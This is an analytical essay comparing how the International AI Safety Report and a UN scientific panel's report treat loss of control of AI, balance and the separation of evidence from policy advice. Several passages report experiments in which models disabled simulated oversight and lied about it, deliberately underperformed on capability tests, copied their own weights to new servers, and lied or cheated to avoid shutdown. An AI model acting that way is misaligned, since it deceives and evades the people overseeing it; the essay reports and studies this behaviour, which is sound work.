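### Loss of control in the AI Safety Report

Each edition has a passage on what experts think about loss of control, and the wording changed each time.

| | Interim report (2024) | First full edition (2025) | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current systems | "no significant loss of control risk" | "lacks the capabilities to pose this risk" | "early signs of relevant capabilities", but not enough |
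| The most sceptical experts | "implausible" | "implausible" | "implausible" |
| Experts in between | "low-likelihood risks" | "modest-likelihood risk" | "sufficiently likely that they merit attention" |
| The most worried experts | "likely" | "likely to occur" | Not mentioned separately |
| Period | None | "within the next several years" | None |

The wording expressed slightly more concern in 2025 than in 2024. The middle group's estimate rose from low to modest, and the new time limit made it a stronger claim, since an event is less likely to happen within a few years than at any time. The 2026 edition dropped the time limit and no longer mentioned the experts who consider loss of control likely. The writers may only have been shortening the passage, because "sufficiently likely" can cover both people who put the chance at 2% and people who put it at 70%. But a policymaker who read only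 the 2026 edition would not learn that some experts expect loss of control to happen.

The evidence changed more than the estimates did. In 2024 much of it was theoretical, such as mathematical proofs that many idealised agents would resist interference and gather resources. The interim report points out that most of this work assumes a randomly chosen goal, whereas developers can influence the goals of real systems. It also cites observations that chatbots changed their stated opinions to match the user's, and that a few systems had learned, without prompting, to mislead others when this helped them achieve a goal. But better training had made some newer models easier to control than older ones. The phrase "highly contentious" appears three times in the section.

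They also noted that people could permanently lose control of some AI systems and still come to little harm, just as computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse. They mentioned extinction only when quoting the 2023 open letter, and added that its signatories had not explicitly referred to loss of control.

The first full edition was slightly out of date when the UK government published it in January 2025. Its writers had stopped work on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI then released early test results for a new model, o3. In a note at the front of the edition, Bengio wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a reasoning test that he and many other experts had thought out of reach until recently. He considered the results relevant to loss of control and other risks, but had no information that could confirm or rule out major new dangers.

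By 2026 the writers could cite many more experiments. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. Models scored lower than usual on capability tests when researchers told them that high scores would restrict their deployment. In one study, researchers presented code and weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) to a model as its own, and the model copied them to new servers. Bengio and colleagues also reported that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, lost track of long tasks, and usually failed in basic ways or got caught when they misbehaved.

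The 2026 report organises this evidence around three conditions for a loss of control. An AI system would need the abilities to undermine control, a tendency to use them that way, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. The report attributes the experts' disagreement to different expectations about these conditions. The 2024 report's explanation gave more weight to what steps society would take to limit the risks and how well those steps would work.

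It is reasonable that two years of experiments did not produce a firmer estimate, because they show what models can do in staged settings, while experts disagree mainly about more capable systems in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues state that the evidence is still insufficient to determine whether today's behaviour would grow into a loss of control. The more recent *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds "weak plausibility" for such scenarios and treats this as a reason to keep monitoring the capabilities that would enable them. That is close to the AI Safety Report's position, so the report's hedging probably reflects the state of the evidence as well as how it was written.

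Other documents that repeat the hedge add less support than they seem to. For example, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a lack of consensus on the likelihood of loss of control, but its source is the AI Safety Report.

The contributors also became less open about their disagreements. In the first two reports they wrote, in the first person, that they continued to disagree on several questions, "minor and major". The 2026 report says only that they "differ on some points".

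### How the UN panel distinguishes AI from other technologies

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI begins the main text of its report by stating that AI is "not simply another emerging technology". Under a heading about why AI is different, it gives four reasons, which do not include loss of control. It calls the pace of adoption unprecedented, describes the concentration of AI in a few hands, expects a massive effect on knowledge work, and explains why AI models often produce fluent text that is false.

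The claim about adoption is the boldest and has the weakest support. The members compare electricity, which took decades to reach most households, with the World Wide Web, which took about 15 years to reach a billion users, and ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in two months. These are three different thresholds. The members give a figure that allows a fairer comparison in the executive summary, where they state that over a billion people now use conversational AI every week. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so AI passed the Web's threshold in less than four years. That is still about four times as fast, but AI could spread over phones and connections that people already had.

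The members also use "adoption" in two senses. In a later box they define it as integrating AI into workflows, decision-making and production, and explain that access alone creates no economic value. Opening a ChatGPT account is not adoption by this definition. They cite a news story about an analyst's note for the 100 million users, and an AI Alliance Network study of AI's next ten years for the statement that traditional policymaking has not kept up.

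On concentration, the members argue that training the most powerful models takes computing resources that only a handful of organisations have. They add the cultural risk that models trained on the same consolidated data may favour dominant languages and points of view. Few experts would object to this claim, which is broader than saying that a few companies will have too much power.

The passage on knowledge work fits none of the four readings. The members say AI is the first technology to massively affect cognitive and creative work. Later in the report, however, they cite Danish data showing almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. They also cite American data in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell by roughly 15% in relative terms. The massive effect may come, but the evidence they cite for it is mixed.

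The passage on false text comes closest to describing harm from the system itself. The members note that about one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness, so a chatbot can give someone dangerous medical advice even when nobody is misusing it and nothing has broken. But a wrong answer is an old kind of product failure, unlike a system that acts against its operators' intentions. Someone who thinks loss of control is impossible could accept everything the members write under this heading.

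Elsewhere the AI reports stress how ordinary AI is. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they point to the slow gains from electricity in factories, and write that the need to reorganise work around AI "matches earlier general-purpose technologies". A reader can therefore find support in the same report for treating AI either as a break with the past or as a repeat of electrification.

### Agents as "a qualitative step change"

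Loss of control is the first of nine points the members list in their section on AI agents, which they describe as "a qualitative step change for both opportunities and risks". They state that the risk of losing control grows significantly as people give AI systems more agency. They also say, in effect, that current oversight cannot be relied on, because it does not robustly cover models that scheme, pretend to share their developers' goals or recognise when they are being tested. They do not say that some experts find this implausible.

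This is bolder than anything Bengio and colleagues wrote about loss of control in February. The members also use stronger verbs, writing that models might "autonomously choose" to do worse on a test and that models have been "lying and cheating" to avoid being shut down. Bengio and colleagues defined deception and similar capabilities by a system's observable outputs, without assuming that the system is conscious.

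The statement is vague in other respects, though. The members don't define loss of control in the July report, so losing control of "one or more AI agents" could mean anything from an agent that deletes the wrong files to one that nobody can ever stop. They also don't say how likely it is or when it might happen. Loss of control is the only one of the nine points without a reference to the literature, although they cite research on deception and test awareness elsewhere. More precise wording might have exposed disagreements among the members, but they may also have run out of time.

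The section ends with a call for better oversight, so that society does not build and deploy systems "with a potential for catastrophic harm". It does not say whether such systems already exist.

The members make another contested claim in the main takeaway of their chapter on the science of AI, where they write that the field is advancing towards networks of agents and, "ultimately, self-improving systems". Recursive self-improvement was the largest disagreement between the AI Futures Project and Narayanan and Kapoor. The members do not predict that self-improving systems would become superintelligent, and they later list these systems among "possible" long-term developments. But in the takeaway they do not hedge the claim or mention any disagreement.

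### "AI is distinct"

The most direct statement that AI is distinctive is in a short passage about acting under uncertainty. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI grants that governments often have to act without knowing enough, but says that "AI is distinct". It gives four reasons: capabilities advance faster than regulation, a few actors build the leading systems, agents are a qualitative break, and "mistakes are not always reversible".

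Each reason matches one of the four readings, though often in a mild form. The phrase about reversibility is the mildest. The sentence is about governing, so the mistakes are most naturally read as policymakers' mistakes, such as letting a company release a model that nobody can withdraw. Many decisions about dams or medicines are irreversible in that sense too. A member who fears extinction and a member who worries about open-weight models could both have agreed to the phrase.

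The members are also inconsistent about institutions. In the section on agents, they write that institutions built for older software do not fit systems that act in the real world. In the executive summary, they call the bodies needed for independent risk assessment "embryonic". Yet they follow the sentence about distinctness by claiming that "most instruments needed already exist" and that the open question is how to apply them. These statements are compatible if the laws and standards exist but nobody has the staff or authority to use them. If the members meant this, the problem is closer to weak enforcement, which is familiar from other industries, than to a danger with no remedy.

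The executive summary does not include the statement that AI is distinct. On its web page, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offers the summary in all six official UN languages, but the full report only in English and French. A delegate who reads neither English nor French can learn from the summary that reliable methods of control are lacking, but not that the Panel considers AI distinct.

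### The list of evidence gaps

Near the end of the report, the members list seven areas in which they "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions": productivity, jobs, chemical and biological misuse by people not acting for a state, the environment, the supply chain, the effectiveness of governance, and the effects of AI on individuals and communities. Loss of control is not on the list, even though Bengio and colleagues had described several gaps in the evidence about it five months earlier. These included the lack of detailed analysis of how a loss of control would happen and the lack of an agreed threshold at which a model's abilities should trigger safeguards.

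An entry on the list would have been an admission of ignorance, so leaving it out doesn't seem to be another case of avoidance. Without the entry, the section on agents reads as more certain than the evidence allows, which could make loss of control look better established than it is. The members call the seven areas examples, so they may not have meant anything by the omission.

### From the report to the headlines

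Much of the public heard about catastrophic risk first. The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, a Reuters story published on the day of the launch, begins with the warning that there are "no guarantees" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, and attributes it to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. But the wording comes from Bengio's personal statement in the panel's press release, which the story quotes two paragraphs later.

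In a similar sentence in the executive summary, the members write that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". An agent can violate an instruction by, for example, sending an email it was told not to send. Bengio replaced the violation of instructions with catastrophic harm, which AI might cause "on its own" or malicious users might cause with it. He also tied his warning to capabilities continuing to increase, a condition the story's opening sentence omits.

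The headline is fairer than the opening sentence, because the members write in the summary that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Their first example, however, is amateurs misusing AI for purposes such as fraud, cyberattacks and biotechnology. They then mention unreliable methods of control, but do not make clear whether they think loss of control could also lead to catastrophe.

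Saying that there are no guarantees is also a weaker claim than it sounds. Regulators approve new drugs even though nobody can guarantee that a drug will never kill a patient. A sceptic could agree with Bengio's sentence, taken literally, and still put the chance of catastrophe close to zero. Most newspaper readers would probably take it to mean that the danger is considerable.

The Panel's web page has a different emphasis. Its "central warning" is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth in capabilities, which is a claim about inadequate safeguards and institutions. The Reuters story covers the lag in government policy and the risk of losing control, but it omits the statement that AI is distinct and the figures on the concentration of computing power. It also omits Ressa's remark about risks to the human species, which would have made a more alarming headline and had even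 less basis in the report.

Politicians have sometimes gone further than the experts in the same report. In his foreword to the UK government's interim report, South Korea's science minister Lee Jong-Ho listed the possibility of "autonomous systems exceeding human control" among the concerns about AI, without mentioning any dispute.

### Whether the reports are evasive

The reports address speed, concentration and institutions directly. The UN AI Panel even claims more about speed than its evidence supports. The reports also address harm from AI systems themselves. Bengio and colleagues state as fact that existing systems sometimes act against their developers' intentions, and the UN AI Panel adds that the risk of losing control is growing.

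On irreversibility, however, the AI Safety Report says that some experts take the possibility of human extinction seriously, but it says so in the section on loss of control and not in the executive summary. The UN AI Panel's report doesn't mention extinction, and its one remark about reversibility could apply to an ordinary policy mistake. If "evasive" means leaving out a claim that informed experts take seriously, the word fits the UN report on this point. It fits the AI Safety Report much less well, because the body of that report includes both the claim and the opposing view.

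On loss of control, the Panel hedged less than the AI Safety Report did, even though its members had to negotiate their text, which might be expected to produce more hedging. The members may have agreed more than outside experts do, or the general wording may have let them sign without agreeing on what would follow. The AI Safety Report was also written under instructions to report disagreement.

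To explain what is new about AI, the members compare it with the steam engine, electricity and the Internet. None of these acts on its own or could end civilisation, so the comparison mostly shows how fast AI is spreading and how few companies control it. A comparison with nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens would have forced them to consider whether AI could do permanent damage and whether anyone could stop it. The July report does not say whether a loss of control could be permanent.

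## Covering every view versus taking a side

The forty members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI begin their executive summary by promising "a balanced analysis" of AI's risks and opportunities. They define "balanced" as a commitment to evaluate data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". They add that they aim to consider only some of the most pressing opportunities and risks, not every possible one.

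Balance in this sense concerns how the members treat evidence. They do not promise equal space for good and bad news, and the word "undue" leaves room for a gloomy conclusion if the data are gloomy. But readers often expect a balanced report to cover everything and to favour nobody as well. These are separate qualities:

- *Comprehensiveness* means covering every relevant topic and every serious view.
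- *Balance* means holding claims that point in opposite directions to the same standard of evidence.
- *Neutrality* means not favouring one set of values or policies over another.

A catalogue that listed every AI risk and accepted the worst estimate of each would be comprehensive but unbalanced. The 2026 AI Safety Report gives evidence for and against a loss of control, so it is fairly balanced on that subject, but it isn't comprehensive because it dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. A text that calls for balance can also fail to be neutral. In their chapter on governance, the UN members write that a "balanced approach" would combine binding laws with voluntary codes. Someone who wants only binding laws, or none, would reject that sentence because of their values, whatever the data showed.

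### What breadth does to a list of risks

The more subjects a report covers, the harder it is for its authors to agree on which matters most. In their chapter on security, the UN members name four "prominent" alignment risks: bias, deception by AI systems, sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them regardless of the facts) and loss of control (a system that nobody can stop). They don't say which is more likely or worse. Loss of control comes first among the nine points on AI agents, but the order is probably not a ranking, since the seventh point is a benefit and the eighth concerns common payment protocols.

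The members must have ranked the subjects to pick the "most pressing", but they give no criteria. Bengio and colleagues write that understanding the risks clearly will let institutions act "in proportion to their severity and likelihood", but they do not rate their eight risks on a common scale for either.

A scale for ranking harms would be hard to agree on. For example, one hypothetical harm is certain to kill 1,000 people a year, while another has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a billion, an average of 100,000 deaths a year. Someone who ranks harms by expected deaths will put the unlikely catastrophe far ahead, while someone who ranks them by the strength of the evidence will put the certain harm first. The choice depends partly on how much weight a person thinks a poorly founded probability deserves. A panel can avoid this argument by listing both harms without ranking them.

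Trying to cover every view also encourages writers to describe two views without saying how many people hold each. For example, Bengio and colleagues write that some economists expect new work to offset job losses, while others argue that automation could significantly reduce employment and wages.

The UN members are more informative about economic growth. They report estimates of AI's contribution to productivity that start below 1% over ten years, and a scenario of full automation in which output rises tenfold and wages fall sharply. They also cite a large survey whose median was about 1.2% a year for the United States by 2030, or nearly 2% if AI advances rapidly. In a footnote they add that most of the disagreement was within scenarios, so experts asked to imagine the same progress in AI still expected different economic effects. This doesn't fit Bengio's statement to reporters that economists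 typically disagree because they picture different futures for AI. The members offer no comparable figures on loss of control, although researchers have been surveyed about that too.

A broad report also tends to give more space to its authors' fields. The UN report has seven chapters on separate domains, each about one and a half to four pages long. When a reporter asked about the global South at the July briefing, Ressa said that a few members worked on health and that agriculture had come up very early, according to UN Transcripts. A full-page box on why language models write fluent falsehoods adapts an article that one member, Bernhard Schölkopf, wrote with Léon Bottou. The passages on neglected languages cite papers co-written by two other members, Anna Korhonen and Tuka Alhanai. The section on agents covers loss of control in three sentences.

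None of this is improper, since people write best about what they know. Schölkopf's box, for example, is among the clearest passages in the report. But forty other specialists would probably have divided the pages differently given the same evidence, so the length of a passage is a poor guide to how serious its subject is.

### False balance in climate reporting

The best-known case of even-handed coverage misleading readers comes from newspapers. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) examined how four leading American newspapers, including the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. They looked at 636 articles, according to SpaceDaily. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to the views that people were warming the planet and that natural changes explained the warming, although climate scientists broadly agreed that people were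 contributing.

According to ScienceBlog, this could help people who wanted to delay action. In 1989 and 1990, government officials overtook scientists as the source these newspapers cited most, and they used sceptics' claims to call for more research before any mandatory action. On what to do about warming, 78% of articles also gave "balanced" coverage to options ranging from cautious to urgent.

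The effect on the public is less certain. Citing the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., the blog Inkstain objected that surveys had repeatedly found that Americans accepted the scientific consensus anyway. Newspaper coverage also improved. McAllister and colleagues later analysed 4,856 articles published in five countries over 15 years and judged about 90% of them accurate on the human contribution to climate change.

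Boykoff criticized what he called "faux balance", such as setting an expert with a mainstream view against a non-expert on the fringe (University of Colorado Boulder, 2011). His example was a 2009 CNN debate about whether global warming existed, in which the host introduced a founder of the Weather Channel as one of "two of the best experts on climate change".

Disagreement about AI, by contrast, is between experts such as Hinton and Narayanan, both of whom advised the 2026 AI Safety Report. At a session on science and AI governance in February 2026, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026), Bengio said that AI scientists, perhaps unlike climate scientists, do not always agree on what to expect or even on how to interpret existing research. Giving both views on loss of control in a report is therefore not false balance in Boykoff's sense.

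A panel could create false balance on narrower claims about how AI models behave. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio points to early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness in leading models and says "We can't be in total denial about those risks". If a panel set these observations against the opinion of someone who denied that they had happened, it would repeat the newspapers' mistake. Both AI series avoid this by stating the observations as findings. On the larger question of whether such behaviour will lead to catastrophe, giving both sides equal weight may turn out to have favoured one of them too much, but nobody can yet say which.

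### Why the choice of scope takes a side

Choosing a report's scope comes before weighing the evidence, and the two series chose different scopes. In the Bletchley Declaration, states mentioned particular safety risks at the frontier of AI as well as broader concerns: human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. Bengio and colleagues cite both parts, but they based the 2026 edition on the frontier risks and left the broader concerns to other assessments, including the UN AI Panel's.

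Because the report covers only general-purpose AI, it omits some of AI's best-documented benefits, perhaps unintentionally. According to the UN members, task-specific AI is delivering "measurable, evidence-backed gains" in science, health, education and agriculture. The report also omits harm from narrow systems, such as faulty software for screening job applicants.

The UN AI Panel has to cover opportunities as well as risks, but states limited it to civilian AI. Its report devotes much of its space to human rights and inequality between countries. A minister who read only that report might conclude that the main problem with AI is unequal access, while one who read only the AI Safety Report might conclude that it is what the systems could do. Accurate statements could lead to either conclusion, much as accurate charts of carbon emissions can draw attention to China or to Europe, depending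 on which figures they show.

Critics have objected to narrow and broad scopes alike. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 civil society groups, trade unions and individuals signed an open letter calling it a "missed opportunity". They complained that it concentrated on speculative dangers from frontier systems and marginalised the people AI was already affecting. The AI Safety Report inherited that focus. Its 2025 edition was broader than the 2026 one, and Bengio explains in his foreword that the scope was narrowed after "extensive consultation", so some of those consulted presumably found the wider version less useful. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper by Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues, had suggested dividing the work between a broad UN process and a separate, more independent report on the risks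 of advanced AI.

The UN report drew requests for both broader coverage and blunter statements. *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a commentary from Fudan University in China, praises the report but lists subjects that deserve more attention, including public computing power, changes to tax and social security, export controls on chips, copyright, and the gap between huge investments in AI and actual revenue. At the launch, a reporter asked the Panel to say plainly whether AI could end humanity.

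Fudan University also commends the members for treating AI neither as a threat nor as a cure. Its commentary says AI is "neither automatically good nor automatically bad", and that what matters is how people design and deploy it and who can use and supervise it. This middle position is itself a claim about the technology. People who fear harm from the system itself believe that a sufficiently capable AI system with the wrong goals would be dangerous whoever owned it. They may be mistaken, but the middle position is no more neutral on this question than theirs.

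A sentence in the UN report has a similar problem. The members write that the harms of general-purpose AI "fall on specific populations". That is true of deepfakes and biased software, but an irreversible loss of control would affect everyone. The members probably didn't mean to deny that this could happen. They were writing about inequality, which they had studied closely, and chose wording that suits that subject.

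### The exchange with reporters in July 2026

At the launch of the UN report, reporters kept asking the co-chairs for recommendations. One from ANSA, an Italian news agency, asked what commitments they would push for at the Global Dialogue in Geneva. An Al Jazeera reporter asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to analyse new models before their release.

Bengio replied that the Panel's role "is not to make recommendations", according to UN Transcripts. Ressa conceded that this might sound like "a cop-out", but said that states would do the prescribing when they met in Geneva. Bengio then said that if the members recommended policies, their work would become "very politicized", which would "pollute" their ability to provide evidence.

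A reporter from Agence France-Presse compared the Panel with the IPCC. She said that thirty years ago the IPCC had also mostly described and explained the science, "and it didn't work", and that many of its experts had since joined the fight against climate change. She asked whether the Panel should at least be able to say that a certain direction "could be the end of humanity".

Bengio answered that the UN had given the policy questions to the Global Dialogue, and that he, Ressa and many of their colleagues also took part in policy debates elsewhere. On the Panel, they separated the evidence from the discussion of what people want. Truth and preferences are "two different kinds of objects", he said, and "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". His example was the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary. Ressa added that policy fails when governments wait for evidence and also when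 they act without it, so they need courage.

Neither co-chair addressed the last part of the question, "If we continue this way, humanity could end." That is a conditional forecast and recommends nothing, so the Panel's mandate does not forbid it. The IPCC regularly says what will happen if emissions continue. The co-chairs could have replied that the members disagreed about such a forecast or found the evidence too weak. Either would have been a scientific reason for leaving it out.

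Their case for withholding judgement rests on three premises:

1. Scientists can establish facts about AI without choosing between people's preferences.
2. A panel that mixes facts with preferences will describe the facts less accurately.
3. Governments will stop listening to a panel that seems to take sides.

Other speakers at the February session gave reasons to keep diagnosis and policy apart. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, argued that people often disagree about solutions because they don't share an understanding of the problem. Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI, gave the example of jobs. If AI is going to eliminate them, the response might be a basic income for everyone, but if it is going to change them, governments should pay for retraining. A politician can't choose sensibly between the two without knowing which to expect, and researchers can help answer that question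 without saying how much a state should spend.

In practice the Panel withholds judgement only on some questions. Ressa told the reporters that the "strongest directional claim" in the report was that governance should move from moderating content to the design of whole systems. "You regulate the persuasion and manipulation machinery itself," she said. The members write that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems, and that banning all access to generative AI for minors would conflict with beneficial uses. These are fairly mild policy judgements about chatbots and children, on which the members presumably agree. They make no judgement about whether companies should slow the development of more capable systems.

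### Whether facts can be separated from preferences

The main philosophical objection to this separation is the argument from *inductive risk*, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. Richard Rudner set it out in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). No amount of evidence proves a hypothesis beyond doubt, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong the evidence must be should depend on how bad a mistake would be. For example, a manufacturer should demand more certainty that a drug is not toxic than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

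Suppose a panel is deciding whether to warn about a danger that is real with probability *p*. Missing a real danger causes a loss of *M*, and raising a false alarm causes a loss of *F*. The average loss is *pM* from staying silent and (1 − *p*)*F* from giving a warning. A warning is the better choice when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which simplifies to *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If missing a danger and raising a false alarm are equally bad, the panel should warn only when the danger is more likely than not. If missing the danger is 99 times as bad, a probability above 1% is enough. Two members can agree that the probability is 5% and still disagree about whether to print a plain warning, because they disagree about how much worse one mistake is than the other.

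Bengio said something similar in February, according to the transcript in Digital Watch. He argued that when a risk is severe enough, policymakers need to pay attention even if scientists have clues but no proof. He compared this to climate tipping points, for which there is also too little past evidence to be sure. If severity lowers the standard of proof for a warning, the science includes a judgement about what would be bad. Bengio might reply that the Panel only reports the clues and leaves policymakers to consider the severity, but its members still have to decide which clues to report.

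In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas argued that such judgements begin much earlier, when researchers classify their data. She discussed a case in which pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. If pathologists classify doubtful cases as malignant, they will miss fewer real dangers but raise more false alarms. Researchers who test AI face a similar choice when a model gives a false answer that could be a deception or a mistake. An assessment panel that reviews their papers relies on how they classified those answers.

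Douglas thinks values may help scientists decide how much evidence is enough, but may not take the place of evidence.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject a hypothesis. They should state how probable it is and let others decide what to do. The same finding can matter for many decisions, and the consequences of error differ for each, so no single standard of proof would suit them all. Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who says the probability is 5% still accepts a claim about a probability, and that claim could also be mistaken. The UN AI Panel has a more practical difficulty, since its members have not published a probability for loss of control and might not be able to agree on one.

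Gregor Betz updated the reply in *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013). He suggested that scientists weaken their claims until nobody could reasonably doubt them, for example by giving a wide range or saying only that an outcome is possible. These claims have hardly any risk of error, so scientists don't need to make a value judgment about how much risk to accept. Both AI series contain many claims like this, including the UN members' statement that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions.

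Betz's method can make every sentence safe, but it doesn't determine which safe sentences to print. All forty members could probably accept both "Nobody has shown that a catastrophic loss of control is impossible" and "Nobody has shown that today's systems could cause one." A summary would alarm readers if it included only the first statement and reassure them if it included only the second. Heavily hedged claims may also go unnoticed. Ressa told reporters that careful warnings are "quiet by nature" and that quiet "loses to loud". She meant this as a reason for journalists to help, but it is also a drawback of the method.

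### Recommendations, silence and distortion

Bengio's IPCC example supports his second premise less than it seems to. The IPCC, like the AI panel, is not allowed to prescribe policy. In Berlin in 2014, governments still fought over figures that grouped emissions by countries' income, though the figures contained no recommendations. The dispute arose because governments have the power to approve the IPCC's text. States have no such power over the AI panel, and that would still be true if its members began to give advice.

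The American geneticists of 1956 are a better example for him, because they had a reason to hide their disagreement when they recommended a radiation limit. If the Panel had to recommend a rule for releasing AI models, members who doubted the rule was needed and members who thought it inadequate would have a similar reason to present a united view of the evidence.

But a panel also influences policy by saying nothing about it. AI companies do not need the UN's permission to release models, so they will keep releasing them while the Panel withholds judgement. An official who opposes new rules can cite the absence of a clear warning, as American politicians in 1989 and 1990 cited scientific uncertainty about the climate. Even if the Panel is neutral in its intentions and methods, its reports cannot be equally useful to people who want to act and people who want to wait.

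This objection doesn't mean that the members should recommend policies. An unfounded warning would influence decisions too, perhaps by keeping a useful medical tool from people who need it. Forty experts also have no special authority to decide how much economic growth a country should give up for greater safety. The objection does give them a reason to explain their silence on a subject, so that readers don't mistake it for reassurance.

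### The fear of losing governments

The evidence is mixed on whether experts lose their audience when they take sides. In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans statements by a fictitious climate scientist. The scientist remained credible in five of the six versions, including one in which he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. He lost credibility only when he advocated building more nuclear power plants.

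Taking a side in an election seems riskier. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. In a 2023 study of more than 4,000 Americans, Floyd Jiuyun Zhang found that Donald Trump's supporters trusted the journal much less after reading about the endorsement, and were less willing to get information about COVID-19 from it. Both studies concern the public. Governments may be more sensitive, because a recommendation can cost them money or commit them to something in a negotiation.

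The UN AI Panel's history is not encouraging for either strategy. Ressa hoped that a report without prescriptions would be usable in Washington, but the United States had voted against the Panel before its members had written anything. Restraint may still help keep the support of the 117 states that voted for the Panel, some of which might not have voted for one that told them what to do. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had proposed another way to keep governments involved, which was to let an advisory council add dissenting footnotes to the experts' report so that a state could object publicly without leaving the process.

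The evidence dilemma makes it hard to stay neutral about when governments should act. Members strengthen the case for waiting if they stress how weak the evidence is, and the case for acting if they stress how quickly AI is changing. At the launch, the Secretary-General, António Guterres, told governments "do not wait". Bengio said he saw it as his role to warn that AI research might accelerate and that "we're not ready". Most listeners would have taken that as advice to prepare.

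Bengio's answer to the dilemma was for decision-makers to choose policies that would hold up whichever scenario came about. He mentioned that some researchers think AI has reached a plateau, though he saw no evidence of this, while others expect exponential progress to continue. His advice is sensible, but a government still has to decide how much to spend now on protection against a scenario that may never happen, which is again a question of values.

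### Offering options instead of advice

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Roger Pielke Jr. described a role for experts between silence and advocacy. An *honest broker of policy alternatives* sets out a wide range of options and explains what is known about each, so that people with different values can choose. A *science arbiter*, by contrast, answers factual questions from decision-makers, and an *issue advocate* tries to narrow their choice to one option. Pielke also warned against experts who promote a policy while claiming only to present the science.

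Ressa came close to describing the Panel as a broker when she told a reporter, "we give the evidence and the options." The members report that over 40 types of governance instruments exist, but they admit there is little evidence of how well these work. Because the Panel can't say what the options would achieve, it is still closer to an arbiter than a broker.

Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the Berlin meeting, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch went further in *Cartography of pathways* (2015). They accept that facts and values are entangled, so they want an assessment to map several policy pathways and state the values each one assumes, rather than try to remove values. It should also trace each pathway's consequences, including side effects. People may then revise their goals as well as their means. For example, someone who wanted cheap energy above all might change their mind after seeing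 how pursuing it would affect the climate.

The UN report already contains part of such a map. A table on AI models compares four degrees of openness by how much control other people gain and how well the developer can prevent misuse, without saying which is best. With the values and assumptions added, a map for the most capable models might look like this:

| Option | Works best if | Main cost | What it puts first |
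|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may download the model | Defenders gain at least as much from it as attackers | Nobody can withdraw a dangerous model | Access and independence |
| Anyone may use the model, but the company keeps control of it | The company's safeguards hold | Other countries depend on the company | Wide use with some oversight |
| Only selected partners may use it | They can repair weaknesses before attackers find them | Most countries go without it | Security |

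A supporter and an opponent of open models could both accept this table and use it to see whether they disagree about the facts in the second column or the priorities in the fourth. Bengio made a similar comparison of two possible futures for reporters. He said that if AI capabilities soon level off, countries everywhere will reach the same plateau and power will be less concentrated. If capabilities keep growing exponentially, he said, the gap between countries is likely to widen, and economic and military power could become tools of domination.

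Mapping policy options requires knowledge that AI researchers mostly lack. Climate economists have models that estimate the cost and warming of different pathways, although critics dispute the assumptions. The 2026 AI Safety Report includes four OECD scenarios for AI capabilities up to 2030, from stagnation to acceleration, but researchers have no comparable models of what a given policy would do in each. Somebody also has to choose which options to map, and members who could never agree to recommend a pause in building more capable systems might find it almost as hard to agree on whether to include one.

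## Whether consensus makes reports understate danger

By 2007 some of the IPCC's own authors were arguing that a report which many experts must agree on tends to make a danger look smaller than it is. Applied to AI, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The members who are least convinced of a claim set its wording, because the others need their agreement.
2. Experts are more often unconvinced that an outcome will be severe than that it will be mild.
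3. The agreed text therefore errs towards mildness.

The claim that consensus makes reports understate danger can mean that a report describes less danger than most of its authors believe there is, which someone could check by asking them. It can also mean that the report describes less danger than there actually is, which usually takes years to find out. If most panel members overestimated a danger, a consensus rule that toned down their report would bring it closer to the truth.

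The IPCC has published projections since 1990, so climate scientists can compare many of them with what later happened. The AI reports go back only to 2024, and two years without a catastrophic loss of control are very weak evidence about whether one will happen.

### Why experts might resist severe claims

A single doubter can dictate the wording only if every member has a veto, and neither AI series gives members one. Doubters on the UN AI Panel can still hold out until colleagues who want a united report give way, but so can members who think a warning is too weak. The need for agreement therefore makes reports milder only if doubts about severe claims are more common or more firmly held than the opposite objection.

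There is some evidence that scientific reports understate danger. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues describe a habit among scientists of "erring on the side of least drama". They think it comes from ordinary scientific values. Scientists treat existing knowledge as correct until someone proves otherwise, and they distrust conclusions that stir up strong emotions.

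Statistical convention has a similar effect. A researcher who tests whether a chemical causes cancer usually claims an effect only if chance alone would produce a result that strong less than 5% of the time. If a small study has a 50% chance of detecting a real effect, it will miss a dangerous chemical half the time but make a harmless one look dangerous only 5% of the time.

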